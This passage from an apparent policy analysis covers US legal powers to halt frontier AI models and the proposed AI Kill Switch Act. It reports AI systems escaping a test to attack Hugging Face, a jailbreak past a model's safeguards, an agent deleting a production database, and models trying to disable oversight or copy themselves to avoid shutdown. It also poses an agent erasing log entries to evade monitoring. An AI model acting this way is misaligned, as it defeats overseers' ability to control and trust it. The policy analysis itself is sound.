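The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department control exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally puts an item on a public list, and companies must then get a license before sending it to certain countries. The Biden administration tried to add the weights of advanced models to that list, but BIS dropped the rule in May 2025.

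BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a license for a particular item. The letter can be confidential, and it takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that new regulations normally require. In August 2022, BIS used such a letter to restrict Nvidia's sales of certain chips to China and Russia, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a Biden-era survey from the Institute for Law & AI. The letter to Anthropic worked the same way.

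The letter cited two legal provisions, and neither fits well. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that one is a rule about military intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet the letter covered almost everyone who is not a US citizen or lawful resident. The other provision allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It suits a new model better, but it still applies only to exports.

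The export act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency's reasoning. A company can still argue in court that Commerce went beyond what Congress authorized or violated the Constitution.

### Is using a model an export?

When someone in Paris uses Fable 5 on an American server, the weights stay on the server and only text crosses the border. If a French engineer uses it from an office in Chicago, nothing leaves the country. The deemed export rule covers this second case. Under that rule, showing the engineer controlled blueprints in Chicago would count as an export to France.

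The Harvard essay argues that the rule does not cover ordinary use of a model:

1. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign national.
2. A release has to reveal the technology itself. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not one either.
3. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. The user sends text and gets text back, much as with cloud computing, which BIS has treated as a service outside its rules.
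4. Letting a foreign national in the United States use the model is therefore not a release, and Commerce had no authority to forbid it.

The argument does not extend to foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since giving them access probably is a release.

Commerce would most likely object to the third step. A rival can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek do this. If enough answers let a rival copy the model's abilities, then access may give it the technology after all.

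The essay responds by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code, the form of a program that computers run and people generally can't read. With enough work, an expert can use object code to reconstruct the readable source code that programmers write, yet the deemed export rule leaves object code out. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers a release. This argument seems right for ordinary customers but is less convincing for a laboratory already running a large distillation campaign. However, the June letter did not single out such users.

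Commerce's case about users abroad is also uncertain. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote access. The vote is some evidence against Commerce's position, because the bill would be unnecessary if existing law already covered remote use. But legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about what the law covers.

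### The best case for Commerce

Rozenshtein nevertheless finds the legal basis for the June order plausible and distinguishes three things that Commerce might control: the weights, the model's outputs, and all access to the model. The weights fit export law best, but a control on them would apply only to Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem.

An argument based on the model's outputs is more promising. Export rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. If Mythos 5 wrote working attack code for a foreign user, the code might be controlled technology, and the user would clearly have received it. Commerce could then argue that only a ban on all foreign access would prevent illegal exports, because Anthropic's filters did not reliably block such answers.

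This argument avoids the problem of what counts as a release, but it does not match the letter well, because the letter restricted the two models as a whole and identified no controlled item that their answers would help someone build. The Harvard essay adds that answers a model has not yet written closely resemble the "potential access" that BIS has said is not a release. The argument also depends on the filters having failed badly, which is harder to show given Anthropic's finding that weaker public models could reproduce Amazon's results.

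Commerce would probably have had trouble defending the June letter as written. It could more easily defend a narrower letter that named the dangerous outputs and explained why the developer could not block them.

Even a valid export order does not apply to Americans, who lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. After the order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to work out which foreign employees could access such models, including indirectly through automated tools. If companies and developers build reliable nationality checks, a similar order would block much less use.

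Export controls also don't stop a developer's American staff from using a model internally. In July, an export order could have kept OpenAI's foreign employees away from its models, but American staff could have continued the test that went wrong.

BIS can reach hosts more easily because it can send them letters directly. But *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes a gray zone in which neither companies nor the government knows who is responsible for controlling access.

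### Sanctions and informational materials

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the basis for most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then block transactions that involve a foreign country or national, usually through the Treasury's sanctions office. The declaration and the blocking order can come on the same day, and the order can bind companies that host models as well as developers.

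IEEPA's advantage over export law is that the Treasury already uses it to restrict services, including some cloud services under its sanctions on Russia. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that the president could make American developers pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad. But the act would not normally cover a sale by an American company to an American customer.

The bigger obstacle is the Berman Amendment, an exception for "informational materials" that stops the president from using IEEPA to block books, films, news and similar material from crossing borders. Federal judges relied on this exception in 2020 when they blocked a ban on TikTok. A chatbot's answers are mostly text, so they arguably qualify too. The government could reply that working attack code is more like a tool than a book, but that would not justify cutting off everyone who uses the model to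 write emails. According to the Harvard essay, IEEPA is an even weaker basis for the June order than export law.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to get factories to make what the military needed. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, and require companies to put certain contracts first. Six agencies hold these powers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system for using them.

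The Institute for Law & AI describes how officials might use the Defense Production Act to slow or stop AI development. They could allocate scarce chips only to developers that met licensing conditions, or order other developers to prioritize different work over dangerous models. In theory, they could also allocate space in a host's data centers. The institute calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the law and thinks it unlikely. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used the act to speed up production of masks, ventilators and vaccines.

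In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to force Anthropic to supply its Claude models without restrictions on military use. Compelling supply is closer to the law's purpose than halting a model would be. Congress renewed the act in 2019 through September 2025, so using it now would also depend on a later extension.

Two lesser-known sections of the act might be more helpful. Section 705 lets the government demand information from companies, and President Biden used it in a 2023 order to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests. Section 708 protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement the president has approved. Rival developers could agree to pause together under it, so that none of them fell behind.

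### Communications, electricity and the courts

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over certain radio stations and devices after proclaiming a war or national emergency. The devices covered are those that can emit electromagnetic radiation within a wide range of frequencies and could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this could arguably include most servers in data centers. If so, the president could order hosts to shut those servers down for all users, including Americans. But the institute reports that no president has used the power in this way, and a court might well doubt that Congress intended a provision about navigational aids to cover AI models. A neighboring provision covers wire communication but requires a war or the threat of one.

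The Energy Department has emergency powers over electricity under the Federal Power Act. Section 202(c) lets the department order companies to generate or deliver power during a shortage or other emergency, and officials have mostly used this section to keep power plants running. Section 215A applies once the president declares a grid security emergency, such as an imminent cyberattack. The department can then order protective measures for up to 15 days at a time, without warning if necessary.

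An attack on the grid by a frontier model might justify an order under Section 215A to disconnect the model's data center. The law requires a "malicious act", though, so a court might have to decide whether a model acting without human direction can commit one. Section 215A would be a poor basis for halting a model that threatened banks or hospitals rather than the grid.

The government can also ask a court to order a halt. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, sometimes before hearing from the other side, and a longer injunction after a hearing. An injunction binds the company being sued, as well as anyone who knows about the order and helps the company violate it, which could include a host. A judge also weighs the government's evidence before the model has to stop, which nobody outside the executive branch did in June.

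Running a dangerous model is not in itself illegal, so the difficulty is finding a law that the developer has broken. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could claim that releasing a model without adequate safeguards is an unfair business practice. It would have to show that the release was likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid, and that the benefits did not outweigh the harm. FTC settlements have required companies to delete models developed with illegally collected data. But the agency has little experience with national security, and some dangerous events, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, mainly harm another business rather than consumers.

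### The "supply chain risk" label

The government used another kind of power against Anthropic before the June order. Claude's terms of use for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and Anthropic refused to drop those limits. On February 27, 2026, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. On March 3, Hegseth formally labeled the company a supply chain risk under two procurement laws.

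Such a label restricts what the Pentagon and its contractors can buy. It does not halt a model, which everyone else can keep using. Courts have treated the label's two legal bases very differently.

On August 27, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the label under the first law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. Judge Rita Lin found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all business with the company. Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026) reports that in April the government appealed her earlier, temporary order.

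The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the label under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, on September 25. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the decision a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that weighing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

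Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses of its technology.

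Congress may narrow the power to label a company a supply chain risk. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a defense bill included language against applying that label to a domestic company for declining contract terms.

These rulings concern procurement, but they suggest how courts might treat a halt. Lin found no urgency that excused the government from hearing Anthropic first. Officials facing a model that was attacking computers would have a much better argument for acting at once, but they would need evidence of the danger. The D.C. Circuit has been more deferential. When it refused to suspend the label in April, it weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing military technology during a war.

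The California case also addressed the Pentagon's argument that Anthropic might shut Claude down in the middle of a military operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic has no backdoor access to Claude once it is running on a national security system, so the government, not the developer, can switch off those copies.

### The Legion suit and major questions

Only one known lawsuit has directly challenged the June order. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform around Fable 5, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. It claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to strike down the order and signaled it would also seek an injunction against enforcement.

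Legion argued that neither the export act nor IEEPA authorized the order, and that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before the executive branch claims a power of great economic or political importance. Rasser describes the doctrine as central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision striking down tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers.

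The argument has some force here. Congress has never clearly said that Commerce may withdraw an AI service from the public, and the June order cut off a product with hundreds of millions of users. But Congress deliberately gave Commerce broad powers over emerging technology, and the order affected two models for less than three weeks, while the tariffs affected much of the economy. Commerce would be more vulnerable to the doctrine if it began using such letters routinely, as a licensing system for new models.

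No judge ruled on any of this, because Legion dropped the case once access returned. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Another halt could easily end without a ruling too, because one that lasts a few weeks may be over before a court rules, and a developer that depends on the government's goodwill has good reason to negotiate.

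### Does the First Amendment protect a model?

In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software. They treated source code as speech and the rules as a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it occurs. A developer wanting to publish its model's weights could make a similar argument. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the government would have a stronger case this time, because weights tell a computer what to do and no human can read them. Legal scholars still disagree about when code counts as speech.

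Export rules mostly avoid the problem by exempting published material, so they largely don't cover open models once the weights are online. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have used the same exemption because so many people had access to Fable 5. This seems doubtful, since the public could use the model but not copy or share it.

A model's answers look more like speech, since people read them and learn from them. Customers could argue that a halt prevents them from receiving information. But a court would probably accept an order based on a model's hacking ability more readily than one based on its political answers, because hacking ability is something the model can do, whatever opinions it expresses.

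The government's motive for a halt order may matter more than whether model weights are speech. Lin ruled against the Pentagon largely because officials' words and actions suggested they were punishing criticism. A developer could bring the same claim against a halt order if officials spoke about the order in the same way.

### Four tests

None of these laws clearly passes all four tests in the table. The last column is a forecast, because courts have ruled only on the supply chain label. An injunction has the best chance of surviving review, but only if the developer has broken a law.

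| Authority | Reaches US users? | Reaches hosts? | Works within hours? | Likely to survive review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls (Commerce) | Not directly; they lose access if the developer cannot sort users by nationality | Yes, if BIS writes to them | Yes | Uncertain for all access; better for weights or specific outputs |
| IEEPA (president, Treasury) | Generally no | Yes, for foreign customers | Yes, once the president declares an emergency | Doubtful, because of the informational materials exception |
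| Defense Production Act (president, six agencies) | In theory | In theory, through data center space | Perhaps, for a single order | Doubtful as a way to halt a model |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) (president) | Yes, if servers count as devices | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, after a proclamation | Unlikely |
| Federal Power Act (Energy Department) | Indirectly | Indirectly, through their power supply | Yes, in a declared grid emergency | Doubtful unless the grid is in danger |
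| Court injunction (for example, sought by the FTC) | Yes | Yes, if they are parties or help to violate it | Sometimes; a day or more is likelier | Good, if the developer has broken a law |
| Supply chain label (Pentagon) | Only the Pentagon and its contractors | Only in their defense work | No; it took days in 2026 | Mixed: one court upheld it and another struck it down, under different laws |

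## What would the AI Kill Switch Act require?

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a frontier model. Unlike an export control, the order would also cover American users. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

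Lieu's office published a copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) with a drafting date of July 13. Its title and stated purpose match those of the introduced bill in the House's official record. PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a tracking service's summary of the introduced bill, gives the same thresholds, deadlines and fines as Lieu's copy.

### Which models and companies it covers

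The bill covers a model if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. DHS determines the price, regardless of what the developer paid. If cloud prices halved, a developer could use twice as much computing power and stay under the limit. California's law avoids this by setting its threshold in computing operations.

A company has to meet three conditions:

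- It operates a covered model, or a system that includes one.
- It makes the model available to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it took in at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Companies that provide a model only for personal, academic or noncommercial use are exempt.

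The revenue condition might leave out the newest models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If the condition applies to each model separately, the bill could not have applied to Fable 5 until January 2027. If it applies to all of a company's covered models together, revenue from Anthropic's older models might have been enough to meet it. The second reading fits the bill's purpose better, but the wording allows either.

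A company does not have to be a model's developer to be covered by the bill. A partner at the law firm Reed Smith, quoted in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, thought the bill was aimed at frontier developers and "the initial systems builders", and that the revenue threshold was high enough to exclude ordinary deployers. A software company with a very popular coding assistant built on another company's model might be covered, but a bank that uses an agent in its customer service almost certainly would not be.

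Whether the Act would cover a company that hosts a model depends on what the company does. A cloud company that sells a model through its own platform makes the model available to others and arguably operates it, so the Act would cover the company if those sales reached $500 million. A company that only rents servers to a developer probably does not operate the model, and the developer is the one offering it to customers. DHS could therefore send orders to some companies that host a model, but probably not all.

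Lieu said in August that the bill as written would not affect open models, according to the CNBC story *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). He called them a difficult problem because people can change a model however they like once it is on the internet, but he did not rule out including them later. A company that releases an open model and also sells access to it could still meet all three conditions for the copies it runs.

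CISA would have to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered model within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that. It would consider the cost to small businesses, the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, and how developers release their models' weights. CISA could use the updates to settle the question about new models' revenue.

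Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that CISA would also set rules for which security incidents are covered. But the bill requires updates only to the definitions of companies and models. If the definition of a covered incident turned out to be wrong, Congress would probably have to fix it.

### What companies would have to be able to do

CISA would have the same 90 days to write rules requiring each covered company to keep the technical ability to do four things:

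- stop inference;
- end users' access to the model;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or DHS identifies as a risk;
- shut the model down.

The bill does not explain how stopping inference differs from shutting a model down. None of the four abilities concerns training, so a company would not have to show that it could stop a training run.

The power to flag users would be broad, because the risk could be a covered incident or merely a violation of the law or the company's terms of service. But DHS could order a suspension only after a covered incident, and the order would have to be proportionate to that incident.

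DHS must also consider requiring companies to have a wider set of measures, graduated by how severe and immediate the risk is:

- throttling the model's speed, its users' access or its computing power;
- disabling or restricting one of its abilities;
- suspending it;
- shutting it down;
- moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

DHS would have to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. It would also have to consider a graduated set of measures, but it would not have to require all of them. Lieu's office describes throttling as an ability that companies would have to maintain, but under the bill's text, CISA could write rules that leave it out.

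TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warned that a government order could interrupt a business that depends on one model, unless the business has a backup system ready. According to TechTarget, some companies already include provisions resembling a kill switch in their contracts with AI vendors.

CISA would also have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model. The binding rules are due three months earlier, so companies might have to build their controls before the standards are published.

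Most of these requirements would be a small change for the largest developers. In June, Anthropic used its existing controls to take two models offline in less than five hours. The bill would add a legal duty to keep such controls working and a federal power to order their use.

### What counts as an incident

DHS could issue an order after any of four kinds of covered incident. Only one of them requires that anybody has come to harm.

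| Kind of incident | What has to happen | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a shutdown | Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down | None |
| Serious harm | The model does something its developer or operator did not intend | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage |
| Concealment | The model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | None |
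| Loss of control | The model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | None |

The bill gives four examples of a loss of control. A model might disobey instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, change its own safety restrictions without permission, subvert the mechanisms for monitoring it or shutting it down, or gain unauthorized access to its own weights.

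The general definition is much broader than these examples. The opinion article *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April. When asked why, the agent replied that it had been trying to fix a problem with login credentials and should have asked first. Such a deletion by a covered model could count as a loss of control, even though the damage fell far short of $100 million. California's law would require a report of a loss of control only if somebody died or was injured.

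An incident is covered only if it takes place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming here means using an attacker's methods to find a system's flaws in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions. The bill does not define "other structured testing".

The incident must also have already happened. If a classified test showed that a model could bring down a power grid, DHS could not order a halt on that basis alone. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act on a "credible risk" of catastrophe. But that phrase appears only in the passage on graduated abilities, not in the section on emergency orders.

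Under this limit, DHS could act early if a model misbehaves on its own, because an act of concealment or disobedience is enough. But if people misuse a model that does what they ask, DHS might have to wait for ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it, the same period California allows. An emergency order might have to wait just as long if DHS had no other source of information. But the bill would let DHS subpoena documents and testimony, which might have helped officials find out in July whose model had attacked Hugging Face. There are few frontier developers, so DHS could have asked each for its records if it had grounds to suspect a covered incident.

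Nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from federal and state public records laws. That might make companies more forthcoming, but outsiders would find it harder to judge whether DHS had overlooked a warning.

### How an order would work

Under the bill, an emergency order has five steps:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determines that a covered incident has occurred. Neither of the two can veto the decision.
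2. The Secretary orders the company to take action in proportion to the nature and immediacy of the incident. This can include any of the four abilities the company has to maintain.
3. The company carries out the order. As soon as practicable, it must also preserve the model's weights and logs, tell operators and users how the order affects them, and confirm to DHS that it has complied.
4. DHS verifies compliance through an audit, the model's data logs, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.
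5. DHS reports to Congress on its reasons, the actions it ordered and the company involved.

Because the company would have to preserve the weights, investigators could study the model after a shutdown, and the company could restart it later. The DHS check would fill an apparent gap in the handling of the June order.

The bill does not require DHS to show the company its evidence, hear from the company before issuing the order, or publish its reasons. It sets no deadline for the report to Congress. An order has no expiry date, so it could remain in force after the company had fixed the problem, unless DHS withdrew it or a court struck it down.

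The company's rights come after the order. The table applies the bill's deadlines to the letter that Anthropic received at 5:21pm on June 12.

| Step | Deadline in the bill | Date in the June example |
|---|---|---|
| The company asks DHS to reconsider | 48 hours after the order | June 14, a Sunday |
| DHS answers; silence counts as a refusal | Five days after the request | June 19, if the company used its full 48 hours |
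| The company asks the D.C. Circuit appeals court to review the order | 60 days after the order | August 11 |

The request to DHS does not suspend the order. The bill neither provides for nor rules out suspension by the court, so a company could ask for it. Without a suspension, a halt as short as the one in June could end before the court ruled.

Only the company that receives an order can use this process. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June letter, would have needed another legal route. The choice of court may also favor the government, because the D.C. Circuit has mostly deferred to the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic. However, the bill does not give DHS the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act that the export act gives Commerce, so a company could probably challenge DHS's reasoning as well as its legal authority.

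### Would the fines be enough?

A company that breaks the act's general requirements could be fined up to $2 million a day. The maximum is $20 million a day for violating the section on emergency orders. Before imposing either fine, DHS must give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and consider the company's good faith, its past violations and whether it disclosed the problem voluntarily.

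The larger fine, $20 million, is small relative to the revenue of the biggest developers. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That is about $185 million a day, so the fine would equal about 11% of one day's revenue. A company that earned much of its revenue from a single model might lose more by switching it off than by paying the fine.

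Anthropic could afford less than its revenue suggests, however, because it had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, or about $6 million a day. The larger fine would have more than quadrupled that loss. Obeying an order would also cost less than the daily revenue, since many customers would presumably switch to one of the company's other models.

Unlike the export law behind the June letter, the bill has no criminal penalties. The Secretary could refer a violation to the Attorney General, who could sue for "appropriate relief". That presumably includes an injunction, and a company that defied one would be in contempt of court. This may well be a greater threat than the fines to a developer determined to keep a model running. However, DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) pointed out that the scheme would rely on private companies' cooperation.

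The bill also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This grace period is reasonable for a fault found in a drill. But if a shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency, the company could argue that it had a month to repair the fault without penalty.

### Four test cases

The bill's wording does not clearly cover either the OpenAI incident or the Fable 5 shutdown, although Rep. Ted Lieu's office claimed when announcing the bill that it addresses the problems behind both.

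**The OpenAI incident.** The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested on their hacking skills, and the bill excludes what happens during structured testing. O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, argues that the bill therefore leaves out the events that prompted lawmakers to act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also notes that the breach began during a test.

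DHS could reply that red-teaming has to take place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. Their actions on another company's servers could therefore count as outside the test, even though it was still running. OpenAI could answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which does not have to be in a controlled environment. Both arguments are plausible, and DHS would not want to argue the point during an emergency.

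The bill might cover the agents' earlier use of a message board more easily than the attack that followed. The board began in training runs, which the bill does not exempt, and DHS might have called its use the pursuit of an unintended goal.

The mismatch may be an accident of timing. The exclusion was already in Lieu's copy of the bill, which dates from the day the break-in ended, more than a week before OpenAI disclosed it. Developers need the exclusion so they can provoke bad behavior in tests without triggering a federal emergency. Congress could keep it but specify that it ends when a model affects systems outside the test.

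Nobody reported any deaths or damage from the Fable 5 jailbreak that Amazon found. The model complied with user requests that Anthropic had intended its safeguards to block, but it did not resist a shutdown or hide anything from its monitors.

DHS could argue that helping someone get past those safeguards was a goal Anthropic did not intend. This would stretch the idea of a loss of control, since the users chose the goal. Amazon's researchers were also probing the model for weaknesses, which may count as red-teaming. So the bill probably would not have allowed the June order. Commerce could still have used export law, because the bill does not limit the government's other powers.

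Suppose a company spends $300 million on computing for a model that only its own researchers use. If the company sells no AI services, the bill does not apply to it. If it does sell them, it is less clear whether the bill covers the internal model. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems offered to others.

But the definition of a covered model depends only on computing cost. Once a company qualifies through its public products, it must be able to stop inference of "a covered technology", which could include an unreleased model. This reading seems closer to the Act's wording. The narrower reading, which excludes unreleased models, also has some support because all three conditions for a covered company refer to the same technology. If it prevailed, DHS would have no authority over the unreleased models that worry many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI most.

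Suppose a coding agent deletes a line from an activity log so that its company's monitoring system will not register a failed command, and the deletion causes no harm. If this happened during ordinary use, it would still be a covered incident, because the bill sets no minimum severity for concealment. California requires a report of deception only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

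The company would have to report the deletion to DHS within 15 days, and DHS could issue an emergency order the same day it learned of the deletion. The order would have to be proportionate, so a shutdown would be hard to defend in court, but a restriction on the agent's access to logs might not be. If such behavior is common, CISA could receive many reports containing little information, or companies might decide for themselves which incidents to report. Failing to report a trivial event might count as a minor violation that the company could correct within 30 days.

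Small signs of trouble preceded the attack on Hugging Face, which supports a low threshold for asking for reports more than it supports one for allowing emergency orders. The bill uses one definition for both and would probably work better with a stricter one for orders.

### The case for the bill

Lieu mainly argues that the government should settle its procedures before an emergency. He calls export control "a blunt trade instrument" and objects that in June the government had no defined thresholds and no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. He says DHS would use the mildest measure that works, with a shutdown as the last resort. The bill itself requires a proportionate response but does not tell DHS to try milder measures first.

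Lieu also compares the bill to product recalls. The government can already take contaminated food off the shelves and order the recall of cars with serious safety defects. The comparison supports having a federal power in general, but safety regulators can often act on a defect before it hurts anyone. Under the bill, DHS could act on a dangerous flaw in a model only after an incident.

Supporters do not think the bill would hold back American developers. Lieu told CNBC that it would not slow their model development. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, said that companies able to monitor and shut down their agents would release products faster and win customers their competitors could not. Moran expects AI to keep advancing and wants people to remain able to control it.

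Other backers say a security risk is already close. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said that in controlled tests, advanced models had tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid shutdown. Connor Leahy of ControlAI called the bill a great step but wanted more work on the risk of human extinction.

Lieu's office also cites polling by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut down their models. That figure does not measure how many voters want DHS to decide when companies use this capability.

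### The case against it

O'Grady, a cybersecurity policy analyst, compares the kill switch to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the NSA developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Within a year, researchers found a flaw that let others exploit that access. O'Grady argues that a mandatory shutdown mechanism would likewise be a deliberate weakness, and that attackers would try to use it against banks, power grids and water systems that depend on AI agents.

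The comparison is loose, as O'Grady partly concedes. The Clipper Chip threatened the secrecy of people's messages, while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. Under the bill, DHS would also act through the company rather than through its own access to a model. The company's staff would carry out DHS's order with controls that large developers mostly already have.

The worry is more serious if companies respond by building a single control that can quickly shut down every copy of a model. An attacker or a disloyal employee who gained access to it could cut off all the company's customers at once. CISA could reduce this risk by requiring several people to approve a shutdown, but the bill does not require it to do so. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, also argues that a kill switch would create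 new dangers for infrastructure without solving the problem, and that regulators should focus on rigorous testing, security by design and resilience.

Another objection is that foreign governments may hesitate to rely on American models that Washington can switch off. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cited a Reuters report, from the day before the bill's introduction, that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. The bill's name is unlikely to have helped them. But allies already learned in June that Washington could cut them off. Published rules might worry them less than a confidential letter, though the bill's only protection for foreign users is a notice that an order affects them.

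O'Grady also thinks that CISA would have too much discretion and that revenue and computing power are poor measures of danger. The second point seems right, because a small company with an efficient training method could build a dangerous model and stay under both thresholds. But CISA would need the discretion O'Grady objects to in order to correct those thresholds. O'Grady would rather have Congress require red-teaming, stronger security and clear rules on liability.

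*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) objects to kill switch proposals in general because it is dangerously unclear who would make the decision, what they would shut off and when a shutdown would be justified. H.R. 9917 names the person who decides, but it is much less clear about internal models and hosts. Its broad definitions of concealment and loss of control largely leave DHS to decide when a shutdown is justified.

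### Where the bill stands

In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. By October 19 it had 12 cosponsors, ten Democrats and two Republicans, according to PRIA. The second Republican, Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, joined Moran in September.

On November 9, Lieu called for Congress to pass the bill in its lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress on January 3. On November 18, House Democrats elected him caucus chair, the fourth-highest post in their leadership. Republicans control the House until January, so he cannot use that post to schedule votes before then. A bill still in committee by December would normally have to be added to a larger bill to pass in time. If Lieu's bill does not pass before the new Congress starts, it expires and he would have to reintroduce it.

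The AI Kill Switch Act should have a better chance of a hearing under Democratic control of the House. Saxena (2026), in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*, reports that on December 1 Lieu predicted more AI hearings and votes under that control. He also planned to release a separate bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year. Lieu wants Congress to set broad standards and let agencies fill in the details, because specific requirements could soon be out of date. The AI Kill Switch Act partly follows that approach. CISA could adjust each year which companies and models the act covers, but only Congress could change the exclusion for testing, which is perhaps the act's most serious flaw.

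## How do the other bills divide the work?

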